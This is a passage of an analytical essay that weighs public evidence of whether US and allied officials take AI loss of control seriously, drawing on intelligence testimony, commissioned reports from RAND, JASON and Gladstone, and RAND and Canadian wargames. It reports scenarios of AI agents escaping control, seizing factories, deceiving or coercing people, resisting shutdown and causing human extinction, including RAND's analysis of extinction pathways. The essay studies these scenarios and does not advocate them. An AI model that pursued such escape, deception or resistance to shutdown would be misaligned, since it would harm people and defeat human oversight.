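Gabbard or her staff did revise other parts of that script. The written statement describes Iran's nuclear enrichment program as "obliterated" and reports no effort to rebuild it, but she told the senators that Iran had been trying to recover from severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure. She also attributed far more of the spoken version to the intelligence community (IC). The phrase "the IC assesses" appears three times in the written statement, and she used it or a close equivalent more than 30 times in the Senate. In the AI passage, she attached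 it to the sentences about China's position and the technology's rapid progress, but not to the one about machines.

She may have left "the IC assesses" off that sentence because "the IC assesses that it will be critical" would be an odd way to give advice. She also used the phrase inconsistently. In the House, she left it off the sentence about AI's rapid progress as well. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the agencies had declined to stand behind the advice.

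Gabbard told both committees that she was conveying the agencies' assessment, not her own opinions. Taken literally, that makes the warning about machines an agency judgment. But its most striking words aren't in the document the agencies published. The agencies may have approved her script separately, or someone in her office may have added the words to make a sentence more vivid. The heads of the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency were at the Senate hearing and did not object, but that shows almost nothing, because officials rarely correct their director in front of senators.

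The published assessment is therefore better evidence of what the agencies would jointly endorse, which was a general statement that people should keep control of AI. The testimony more strongly suggests that someone near the top of the intelligence community, possibly Gabbard, a speechwriter or an analyst, was thinking about machines acting against people. The administration was promoting rapid adoption of AI at the time, so adding the warning was not an obvious way to please the White House.

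Neither text shows how the agencies rank AI against other threats. Gabbard said the assessment followed the order of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy. Analysts who thought AI was the greatest danger would still have had to list it after threats at the border.

### Testing Klippenstein's inference

The journalist Ken Klippenstein drew a much firmer conclusion from the same assessment. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (Klippenstein, 2026), published on September 14, he concluded that the agencies believe AI simply magnifies existing threats. He quoted the two sentences about control and a line from the foreword about AI and quantum computing affecting national security. He called these the "sum total" of what the 18 agencies had to say about AI's dangers, and pointed out that they mention no human extinction, superintelligence or machine uprising.

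His quotations don't support that conclusion very well. Two of the three are about humans keeping control and the risk of AI autonomy, and neither describes AI magnifying an older threat. The third doesn't indicate what the effect on national security would be. His support for the idea that AI magnifies older threats comes mainly from the Department of Homeland Security and from studies by RAND researchers, who don't speak for the agencies.

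The agencies also discussed AI outside those three sentences. They opened the technology chapter by warning that AI and quantum computing create new risks "across the spectrum of domestic and national security interests" that need serious analysis and mitigation from the outset. They also wrote that other countries' progress in AI was challenging US security advantages. The phrase "new risks" is vague, but it is in tension with a claim that the agencies see only old risks.

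Klippenstein doesn't mention Gabbard's testimony, but he could have used it to make a better argument for a more modest claim. He wrote that the agencies "echo none of the hysterics" in the news, and her warning about machines violating the interests of the American people echoes them at least faintly. But she also told the Senate that AI "will likely accelerate" threats in cyberspace, and gave the example of criminals who had used an AI tool for extortion in August 2025. That statement clearly describes AI magnifying an existing threat, and it includes a named kind of actor, a real incident and a word from the likelihood scale, all of which the warning about machines lacked.

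The assessment focuses on the coming year, which weakens his inference from its silence, though perhaps less than one might expect. An analyst who expected AI to become uncontrollable in 2032 could reasonably leave that out. But the agencies sometimes looked further ahead. They projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the US homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they said they would include some threats where acting soon might prevent worse ones later.

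The assessment was also six months old when Klippenstein wrote. It dates from March, before the AI agent incidents of July and August, so it can't show whether the agencies' views had changed by September.

Silence about loss of control would be stronger evidence of officials' views if these agencies ordinarily covered the subject. They mostly watch foreign governments, terrorists and criminals, while many of the most advanced AI models belong to American companies, so an escape from a California data center might not seem like their business. This explanation has limits, because in the 2026 edition the agencies warned that advances in biotechnology could raise the potential for accidental releases of pathogens, but they gave no similar warning about AI systems escaping.

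Omissions from this edition are an unreliable guide to what officials take seriously. Defense One reported that the agencies left out disinformation, although members of the House Intelligence Committee were still warning about Chinese, Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that summer. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies understated cyber risks and China's strategy toward Taiwan. If the agencies played down dangers they had studied for decades, their silence about a much newer one is weak evidence. By the reasoning set out earlier, it should make a reader only slightly less confident that they take loss of control seriously.

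A narrower version of Klippenstein's claim is correct. The agencies' public assessment of March 2026 described no scenario in which AI escapes human control and gave no probability of one. The AI dangers that officials described most concretely were faster and more effective versions of things people already do, such as hacking and choosing targets. Klippenstein is also right that nothing in the assessment supports headlines about extinction. But on the public evidence, the agencies made no judgment about loss of control, not even that it was unlikely.

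### The homeland threat assessment

Klippenstein's best quotation about AI magnifying threats comes from the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) yearly threat assessment. In the 2025 edition, DHS wrote that generative AI would have the unintended consequence of "adding layers of complexity to the threats we face". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes a more specific passage, in which DHS expected hackers to keep using AI to "incrementally enhance" their ability to write malware, find weaknesses in software and deceive people. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, DHS also thought foreign states could use AI to work faster and more effectively.

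Klippenstein lists five AI problems from this edition: disinformation, cybercrime, extremism, the spread of chemical and biological knowledge, and people breaking AI's safety controls or poisoning its training data. In all five, the danger comes from a person. The last is the closest to loss of control, since a model might behave in ways its developers never intended once someone has removed its safety controls.

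This is fairly good evidence that in autumn 2024 DHS saw AI as making existing threats worse, but much weaker evidence that it still did in September 2026. DHS released the assessment on October 2, 2024, under a different president and almost two years before Klippenstein cited it as the most recent. The assessment also gives the view of one department, not of all 18 intelligence organizations.

The format of these assessments leaves little room for an AI that escapes human control. The main chapters of DHS's *Homeland Threat Assessment 2024* (2023), for example, match the department's responsibilities. They include chapters on critical infrastructure and economic security, with sections on espionage, cyberattacks for profit and similar crimes. An analyst worried about such an AI would have had to discuss it under a heading about attacks by people.

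A later edition apparently exists in draft. *Leaked Doc* (Klippenstein) describes an unpublished 2026 assessment with four sections, on the border, critical infrastructure, economic security and public safety. Klippenstein reports that domestic terrorism is its main concern, and he doesn't mention AI. But his article is about the government's interest in its own citizens, so he could easily have left out a paragraph about AI. His account shows that the four-part format survived a change of president, but it reveals very little about what DHS now thinks of AI.

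### "Black swans" in a congressional review

On August 31, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee published a review of how well the government had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. The review is a congressional text, so it is direct evidence only of what the committee's members were willing to say. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* estimates that about a tenth of the text relates to AI and describes the committee as "spooked".

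One of the 20 recommendations in the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) is to address "Black Swan" risks from AI. A black swan is a rare disaster that few people saw coming. The recommendation is about terrorists, because the committee feared that advanced models would make it much easier for "any rogue actor" to develop weapons of mass destruction. A reader who knows the AI safety debate might mistake it for a warning about a system escaping its makers.

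The whole recommendation is about misuse, though a keyword search could make it look like a warning about loss of control. The rogue in this passage is a person, and the committee described the use of a model to help build a bioweapon as "difficult to fully control". It also wrote that advanced models "amplify existing risks", most prominently terrorism, which is very close to Klippenstein's reading of the agencies. The committee did call for rigorous testing and human oversight, but as conditions for the agencies' own faster adoption of AI.

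A review of the 9/11 Commission was likely to approach AI through terrorism, so it is unsurprising that this one doesn't mention loss of control. The omission is still slightly more informative than a similar gap in a newspaper article, because the committee receives classified intelligence, and urgent warnings from the agencies about uncontrollable AI might have influenced its recommendations. But the review's AI passages draw on public testimony from outside experts, not on anything it attributes to the agencies.

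One of those experts, Benjamin Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, had reminded the committee that the government failed before September 11 because it couldn't take seriously a threat that didn't fit its existing categories, and he suggested that AI posed a similar challenge. The committee quoted him at length but illustrated his point with hackers, propagandists and spies, who all fit the existing categories. Buchanan also testified that the most important data about AI come from private companies. If he is right, the agencies may have had too little information of their own to judge loss of control, whatever their analysts suspected.

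## Reading risk reports that governments commission

Agencies that know too little about AI to judge loss of control themselves can pay outsiders to study it, and several US offices have done so since 2016. These outsiders have written about the subject at much greater length than intelligence analysts do, and journalists often quote them as if they spoke for the government. Commissioning a report shows that an office thought the question was worth funding, but not that anyone there accepted the answer.

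To judge what a report reveals about officials' views, it helps to know who commissioned it, whether they were required to, how they chose the authors, what disclaimer it carries, and whether any agency acted on its findings.

### Whether the office had a choice

In late 2022 the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a small company, to assess the dangers of advanced AI. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* reports that the work began in October, a month before ChatGPT's release, while GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* reports that the department commissioned it in November. TIME reported that the federal contract was worth $250,000. Congress doesn't seem to have required the study.

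A December 2022 law, now part of the U.S. Code, required DHS and its disaster agency, FEMA, to report within a year on dangers that could set back civilization or end humanity, and to do so again every ten years. They gave the work to a research center that RAND runs for DHS under a standing contract. The center produced *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024).

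The law required DHS to have the RAND assessment done even if its leaders thought an AI takeover was nonsense, so the assessment's existence is almost no evidence of their views (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The State Department's contract is better evidence. Suppose officials who took the threat seriously had a 30 percent chance of commissioning such a study, and officials who didn't had a 10 percent chance. The likelihood ratio would then be 3, and a reader who had put the probability that the officials took the threat seriously at 30 percent would raise it to about 56 percent. That estimate applies only to the officials who approved the contract, which at $250,000 was small enough that the secretary of state may never have heard of it.

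DHS and FEMA made one choice themselves, which was to ask RAND to cover AI. Congress had listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", without mentioning AI. DHS and FEMA included AI under that last heading, although by 2023 almost anyone would have thought of it.

### What the Pentagon asked JASON

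JASON is a group of scientists, mostly academics, who advise the US government. In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked it to explain recent advances in AI and how they related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. JASON's report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), includes the office's instructions word for word. These instructions are better evidence of what Pentagon officials were thinking than anything else in the report.

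In one question, the sponsor cited a 2015 open letter on AI whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The sponsor asked whether people could trust AI agents, and whether they could build in enough control "to ensure that these systems do what we want them to do". A defense official was thus asking about misalignment in writing more than six years before ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject. In the same instructions, the sponsor complained that existing robots coped badly with unfamiliar environments and argued that "we must develop the science base" for AGI. The sponsor wanted more capable machines and had heard that they might be hard to control, so the question seems to reflect curiosity more than fear.

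JASON replied that methods for verifying the behavior of AI agents were immature. It dismissed the claimed existential threats, writing that to most computer scientists they "seem at best uninformed". JASON argued that these fears were about AGI, a small research area that showed no sign of the revolution under way in the rest of AI. It said that military systems that people called autonomous, such as an unmanned strike aircraft, followed complicated rules and were not even a small step toward machines that set their own goals. It also quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers, who had found that nobody had built a machine with its own long-term goals or was likely to soon.

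JASON based this judgment on the technology of 2016 and three days of unclassified briefings, largely from academics. One briefer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was already warning in public that advanced AI might be hard to control, so JASON had probably heard the opposing case. It wasn't briefed on the Pentagon's own AI development programs. The report is weak evidence that the Pentagon dismisses loss of control, because it gives outside scientists' views on systems that no longer resemble the leading ones.

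JASON was more worried about ordinary engineering problems. It found that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, was weak on what it called the "ilities", such as reliability, accountability and verifiability. Neural networks could fail in ways people had little intuition for. It recommended that the Pentagon support work on these weaknesses and keep its AGI research modest. Under the rules for sorting passages about control, nearly all of this advice belongs in the category of faulty machines.

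### How the choice of authors affects the answer

Gladstone, the State Department's contractor, was very different from JASON. It was a four-person firm, only a year old when it got the contract, and its business was writing such reports and briefing officials on AI safety. Its founders, the brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris, wrote the report with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. They consulted more than 200 people, including researchers and executives at leading AI companies, cybersecurity experts and national security officials from several countries.

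The government-commissioned report identified two main dangers, weaponization and loss of control, and warned of a possible "extinction-level threat". Its plan, which Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) outlines, starts with interim safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain. The government would use the time gained to build expertise, then create a new agency to regulate AI under domestic law, and finally extend the system to other countries.

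GZERO Media says the interviews asked people what risks kept them "up at night". That question tends to draw alarming answers, and people who thought the risks were exaggerated may have been less inclined to talk to a firm specializing in them. The interviews with security officials would be valuable evidence if their answers had been counted separately, but a warning drawn from 200 conversations with officials and others can't show what the officials believed.

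The choice of contractor might reveal more about officials' views than the findings do, because an office that wanted reassurance would probably not have hired AI safety specialists. beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* reproduces a summary according to which the State Department commissioned the first assessment of risk from "weaponized and misaligned AI". If the 2022 contract used the word "misaligned", somebody in the department had adopted a technical term that few people outside AI research knew at the time. But Gladstone, the contractor, may have supplied the word in its original pitch or when it described the project in 2024, so the contract would be better evidence than the report.

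The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, was a third kind of author. Members of Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the secretaries of defense and commerce appointed the others. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was chair, and a former deputy secretary of defense was vice chair. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also served. The final report, published in March 2021, opened by warning that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era.

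The commissioners mostly wanted the government to adopt AI faster and stay ahead of China. They devoted a chapter to "justified confidence" in AI systems, by which they meant confidence that the systems would work as intended in the field, which testing and good engineering could provide. They also urged the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

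Each group reached roughly the conclusion its background would suggest. Any of them could still be right, since people who specialize in a danger may know more about it. But an official who commissions a report can often guess its conclusion beforehand, so a second alarming report from the same kind of author would add little.

### RAND's missing likelihood

In the 2022 law, Congress asked for separate estimates of how likely each threat was and how much harm it would do, where such estimates were "reasonably feasible and credible". Willis and colleagues gave numbers for several hazards but declined to give one for AI.

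| Hazard | Likelihood in the RAND assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Supervolcano eruption | about once in 15,000 years |
| Asteroid about 3 km across | about once in 10 million years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | less than 1 percent |
| Nuclear war this century | published estimates from negligible to more than 80 percent |
| Catastrophe involving AI | "deeply uncertain" |

The supervolcano figure implies a chance of about 0.2 percent over the 30 years that Congress asked about. Geologists can date old eruptions, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Willis and colleagues cite surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, was 2 to 5 percent. Willis and colleagues treat these figures as opinions that show the need for research.

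Their main conclusion was that AI amplifies older dangers. For example, a decision-support system might wrongly report an incoming nuclear strike, or a model might help someone design a pathogen. They wrote that there was "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover "could occur in the next 30 years", and they described hypotheses about it as thought exercises in "philosophical AI circles".

An AI system that might take over in 2045 need not have left much trace by 2024, so the missing evidence is only a weak reason to expect no takeover before the 2050s, though a hurried reader could take the assessment as ruling one out. Willis and colleagues had also found some of the traces one might look for. Elsewhere in the same chapter, they cite research suggesting that training a model to be honest can make it better at dishonesty, and they warn that systems behaving adversarially might be hard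 to shut down. Their summary lists "human disempowerment" among the most significant possible consequences of AI. The summary and the chapter differ enough in tone that two people could quote the assessment in support of opposite views.

For every hazard except AI, the RAND researchers suggested ways to recover, such as stockpiling food. They marked response and recovery "not applicable" for AI because the possible pathways were too uncertain. The following year, Somani and colleagues, also at RAND, called loss of control increasingly plausible and recommended preparing emergency responses to it. They noted that nobody had set a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger such a response. The two reports differ enough that it makes little sense to treat either as RAND's view of loss of control, let alone the government's.

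### Who paid for RAND's extinction study

RAND's May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is easy to confuse with the assessment for DHS. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who led it, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he proposed the project himself. RAND almost certainly paid for it too. The next report in the same numbered series, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), had no government sponsor and relied on gifts and RAND's operating income. The center behind that report also received a $6 million gift that Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* describes as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The extinction study is therefore evidence of what interests RAND's researchers and perhaps its donors, not of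 which questions officials wanted answered.

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human existence. They examined how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone. (The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls this wargaming, but the team was analyzing scenarios.) Nuclear war didn't disprove the hypothesis, because some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, enough to rebuild, so an AI would also have to hunt down isolated survivors, which the team couldn't rule out. The clearest threat was the secret manufacture of a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful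 greenhouse gases, which could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

In each case the AI would need to have the goal of causing human extinction, control key physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps unintentionally, but he opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits.

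The RAND team asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and deliberately didn't ask whether it would try. That question leaves out nearly everything that makes loss of control a security problem, including disasters that kill a billion people but not everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the team also made the AI's task look too hard, because an AI that had already taken control could order some people to kill others and would have unlimited time to finish. The objection seems right if people have lost control permanently, but it assumes that an AI has taken control, which many skeptics consider the least likely step.

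### Disclaimers and headlines

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) state on the first page of *Defense in Depth*, the Gladstone report, that their views "do not reflect the views" of the State Department or the US government. The RAND assessment has a softer notice, that its results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy", which literally leaves open whether the department agrees. Contractors print such notices whatever their clients think, so the difference in wording probably comes from the two departments' templates.

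Many headlines used the government's name anyway. CDO Magazine's *AI Poses “Extinction Level” Threat, Needs Dedicated Agency* (2024) called Gladstone's work a "US Govt Authorized Report", which suggests approval. Claims Journal's headline more accurately called the report "government commissioned", but stated as fact that AI is creating new categories of weapons of mass destruction. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, similarly introduced RAND's work as "a new U.S. government assessment". Congress had asked for a government assessment, but RAND wrote the judgments in it.

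When CNN asked about the Gladstone report in March 2024, a State Department official confirmed that the department had commissioned it but stressed that it did not represent the government's views. A White House spokesperson praised Biden's executive order on AI and urged Congress to legislate. Neither disputed the warning about loss of control. Officials could have given these answers whether they agreed with the report or thought it absurd, because endorsing it would have committed the government to a very ambitious plan and rejecting it would have started an argument.

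Attributing a report to the wrong author can make officials look either more or less worried than they are. Someone who took the RAND assessment as the view of DHS would conclude that the department considered AI takeover a matter of philosophical speculation. They would also conclude that it was open to pausing AI development, since Willis and colleagues list a pause among the options for reducing the risk. In June 2024, while the assessment was still in progress, DHS published a report on AI in its own name. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), that report starkly warned that AI could help "malign actors" carry out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. This warning about misuse is much better evidence of the department's position than the RAND assessment.

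### What state backing means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* involves more governments than any of these American studies. Britain commissioned the series after hosting an AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and provides the staff who coordinate it. About 30 countries, along with the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the other independent experts decide what to write. They discuss loss of control at length and report that experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

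A government that backs the series has agreed that the science is worth reviewing and accepted loss of control as part of the subject, without endorsing any particular sentence. Its backing is slightly stronger evidence than silence, because a government that found the topic ridiculous could have complained or withdrawn. Many of the panel members are academics or officials from science and technology bodies, so their participation is weak evidence about the views of defense ministries. Singapore's government played a similar role in the *Singapore Consensus* by convening the 2025 meeting where researchers drew up the first version.

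TIME reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition after supporting the previous one. The Trump administration may have taken AI risks less seriously, but it was also generally pulling away from international efforts to govern AI and would probably have declined whatever its security officials thought about loss of control.

### From reports to policy

In the United States, a research office commissioned work from JASON, and a research directorate and a disaster agency commissioned work from RAND. The State Department's under secretary for arms control also requested a study from the department's outside advisory board, according to ExecutiveGov. These offices exist partly to think about new or remote dangers. No intelligence agency or military command commissioned any of the main public reports, though either could have commissioned classified work.

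Officials sometimes turn advice into policy, which makes it much stronger evidence of their views. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed that the Pentagon be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The department shortened the phrase to "unintended behavior" and put the idea in its 2020 ethical principles, which Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons. Officials had to read and edit that wording and accept its consequences. The security commission's advice on nuclear weapons also matches the commitment that the Pentagon published in 2022, but the commissioners had presented it as existing policy, so they may have changed only how openly officials stated that policy.

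Gladstone's influence is harder to find. Biden's order mentioning models that evade human control was issued in October 2023, four months before Gladstone finished its report. The firm could have influenced the order through briefings, or the order and the report could both have drawn on the same AI safety research. Biden left office without creating the regulator that Gladstone wanted, and the tests in Trump's June 2026 order measure hacking ability, which Gladstone would have counted under weaponization.

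## Reading wargames and tabletop exercises

Commissioned reports mostly record what outside experts think, whereas a tabletop exercise asks at least some officials to make decisions themselves. RAND's "Robot Insurgency", which Smith and colleagues published on October 22, 2025, is probably the best-documented public exercise on loss of control. It is useful evidence of how people would respond to AI agents that nobody controls, but it contains almost no evidence of whether they expect such agents to appear.

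### How "Robot Insurgency" worked

RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. The players needed no preparation. A facilitator played the national security adviser and led each simulated meeting of the Principals Committee. The players had to work out what the crisis meant for US security, discuss options from their imaginary staffs, and recommend a response to the president.

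Smith and colleagues asked for only light role-play. Someone playing the treasury secretary represented the Treasury's interests but didn't have to stick to them or imitate a real secretary. Players' statements therefore reflected both their roles and their own opinions.

In the first turn, an expert briefed the players on a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attack hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks, and a fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks worldwide. Nobody told the players who was responsible.

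The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had since spread through machinery around the world and were taking control of factories. The agents didn't communicate, and their motives were unknown. The players then decided what to do, and the facilitator asked them to look back at their first decisions.

The scenario was set in the near future, and RAND told players to assume that technology, politics and the country's weak points had changed little since 2025.

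### What the players wanted

Players in all four runs discussed who had launched the attack. Smith and colleagues put Chinese involvement in the first of their seven key issues, but don't report that players raised it first. The players' preferred response depended heavily on who was responsible. They thought they could not both confront China and work with it against a rogue AI. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.

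Because a wrong guess about who was to blame would be so harmful, players also looked for measures that would help regardless of who it was. They suggested hardening the networks that run critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Players in every run wanted to attack the agents once they knew about them, but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. They wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, and a better understanding of what might motivate a rogue AI. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications everyone would need to coordinate a response. In two runs, players disagreed about what the public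 should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others thought this could wreck equipment needed for recovery.

Many players thought the government's current capabilities were inadequate. They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and indicated that the United States had not thought one through or built the means to carry it out.

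That complaint comes closer than anything else in the report to expressing a belief about the real world. The players were supposed to assume present-day vulnerabilities, and the officials among them would have known something about existing plans, though perhaps not about classified ones in other agencies. If they were right, the complaint is mild evidence that the government as a whole did not take loss of control very seriously in spring 2025, because it hadn't reached the fourth level of engagement, planning. The players themselves may have been more worried than the government as a whole.

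### Why playing along isn't believing

Players' moves in a wargame don't reveal how likely they think its scenario is, just as leaving a building during a fire drill doesn't reveal how likely someone thinks a fire is. Players have to accept the scenario to keep the game going, so a player told that AI agents are seizing factories can't object that such agents are impossible.

Suppose a player who takes loss of control seriously has a 95 percent chance of asking for a plan to stop the agents, and a player who thinks the idea is nonsense has a 90 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so if the player asks for a plan, a reader who thought there was a 30 percent chance that the player took loss of control seriously should raise that to 31 percent.

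The goal of RAND's exercises is preparedness rather than prediction, according to Rich Girven, who wrote about the series for RAND's center on the geopolitics of AGI. Smith and colleagues say they emphasized loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large, although it is unclear how the risk might arise. The choice of threat is therefore evidence of what RAND's researchers considered worth studying.

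The first turn looks more promising as evidence of belief because players had to suggest culprits themselves, but Smith and colleagues don't report who suggested which culprit, or when. It would have been informative if several officials had named a rogue AI before anyone mentioned one. However, the published outline of the turn already has the government considering a shutdown of digital systems "to contain AI agents", as well as military options against states that appear to be implicated. The players also knew the exercise was about AGI and had been given strong hints about both China and AI.

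The report also doesn't mention any player dismissing the premise as absurd, which wargamers call "fighting the scenario". Such a dismissal would be decent evidence of disbelief, but its absence from the report is weak evidence of belief, since the notetakers were listening for something else.

### Seventeen officials among fifty players

A reader might assume from the setting that senior officials filled most of the seats. The report's count of participants gives a different picture:

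| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Officials among all players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 of 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 of 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 of 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 of 11 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 17 of 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of them were in the fourth run. The other three runs had six officials among 39 players. In the third run, nine junior analysts, two senior analysts and one current or former government employee played the country's most powerful officials.

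Smith and colleagues don't separate what officials wanted from what analysts wanted. When they report that players in "all exercises" sought something, the fourth run is good evidence that officials sought it, but the third provides hardly any. Findings from only some of the runs are harder to use. For example, the report doesn't identify the two runs in which players debated about the public. Officials could have been three of the 26 players, if these were the first and third runs, or 14 of the 24, if they were the second and fourth.

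Even 17 may overstate the number from the national security establishment. RAND invited people from the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies, but also from the Treasury and the Commerce Department. The table doesn't separate these groups or distinguish current officials from former ones.

The officials were not a random sample either. RAND started with people whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect. It also invited people recommended by other invitees or by its own AI experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This is a sensible way to find players who can contribute to a two-hour discussion, but an official who considered rogue AI a waste of time was unlikely to be invited and probably less likely to accept.

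### How a discussion became findings

The facilitator's job was to draw out responses from the group. Good facilitators do this partly by encouraging people to treat the problem as real, so a skeptic may have seemed more convinced than he was. The staff options probably had a similar effect, since players who hadn't thought about shutting down robots might endorse the idea when they saw it in a briefing.

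Dedicated notetakers then recorded the issues players struggled with and the capabilities and plans they wanted, including needs they only implied. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions later reviewed the notes and decided which judgments had mattered most.

This process filters the evidence several times before it reaches a reader. If a player asked whether anyone could switch off the power grid's control software, a notetaker might record a need for targeted shutdowns, and an analyst might combine that with similar notes from other runs. The published finding would fairly summarize what the group needed, but the player could just as easily have been thinking about Chinese hackers as about AI loss of control. The report also uses phrases such as "many participants" without giving numbers.

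Gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy, Longview, Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the exercise. Several of them also fund work on AI safety. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no reason to doubt that here. But donors can still affect which subjects get studied, so the number of exercises about AI catastrophe is a poor guide to how much officials worry about it.

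The four runs also differed slightly, because Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the options as they went along to sharpen the discussion. The report doesn't list the changes. If the runs are numbered in order, the group made up entirely of officials played the most heavily revised version. Any difference between that group and the analysts could have come from the revisions.

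### RAND's other scenarios

"Robot Insurgency" is part of a larger series. According to Girven, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, for more than 1,400 player hours, or an average of 13 or 14 players per two-hour session. The players included researchers, technologists and industry leaders as well as policymakers. Girven says a future report will cover another scenario, "Cyber Surprise".

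"Two Moonshots" reveals more about beliefs than "Robot Insurgency", although it contains no rogue AI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs. The players first learned that China was starting a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. A leading US company then announced that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked for government support.

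The scenario left the players to decide how much the dangers of AI mattered, so their advice probably reflected opinions they already held. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI work or countering China's. Those who emphasized safety risks were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

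RAND's published takeaways don't give the number of officials in each camp. Players in the cautious camp weren't necessarily thinking of loss of control, because "threats to humanity" could also include engineered pathogens or a war fought with AI. The exercise does suggest that some players, who may or may not have been officials, came with real concerns about safety and that others gave those concerns lower priority than China.

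"Viral Uplift" had more players but is less relevant to loss of control, because its scenario combined an accident with misuse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts took part in ten runs. In the scenario, people accidentally released an AI-generated virus that caused a pandemic, while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons.

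The players' top priority in "Viral Uplift" was better biological surveillance and early warning. In "Robot Insurgency", players wanted ways to shut down machines. Players tend to ask for protection against the threat in the scenario they have just played, so someone who attended both exercises might have asked for both kinds of protection without thinking either disaster likely.

### Canada's rogue superintelligence workshop

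Canada's government took a more direct part in an exercise than the US government did in RAND's. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a full-day workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

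The participants discussed how AI might develop by 2030. In one scenario, progress stalled. In others, companies or states controlled artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. In the last scenario, one or more superintelligent systems escaped control, recruited people by hiring, threatening or persuading them, and eventually killed or disempowered humanity.

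Participants who discussed that scenario named extinction, enslavement and disempowerment as the greatest risks. They expected events to move faster than decision-makers could. Like RAND's players, they considered trying to learn the system's motives and using electromagnetic pulses, although they recognized that destroying the world's electronics would cause mass starvation. Their main recommendation was to use international agreements to prevent anyone from building such a system.

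This answer followed largely from the scenario, which assumed that such a system would most likely be unstoppable once it could outthink humanity. Anyone who accepts that assumption will prefer prevention. The resemblance to RAND's results is weak evidence because both groups were responding to similar premises.

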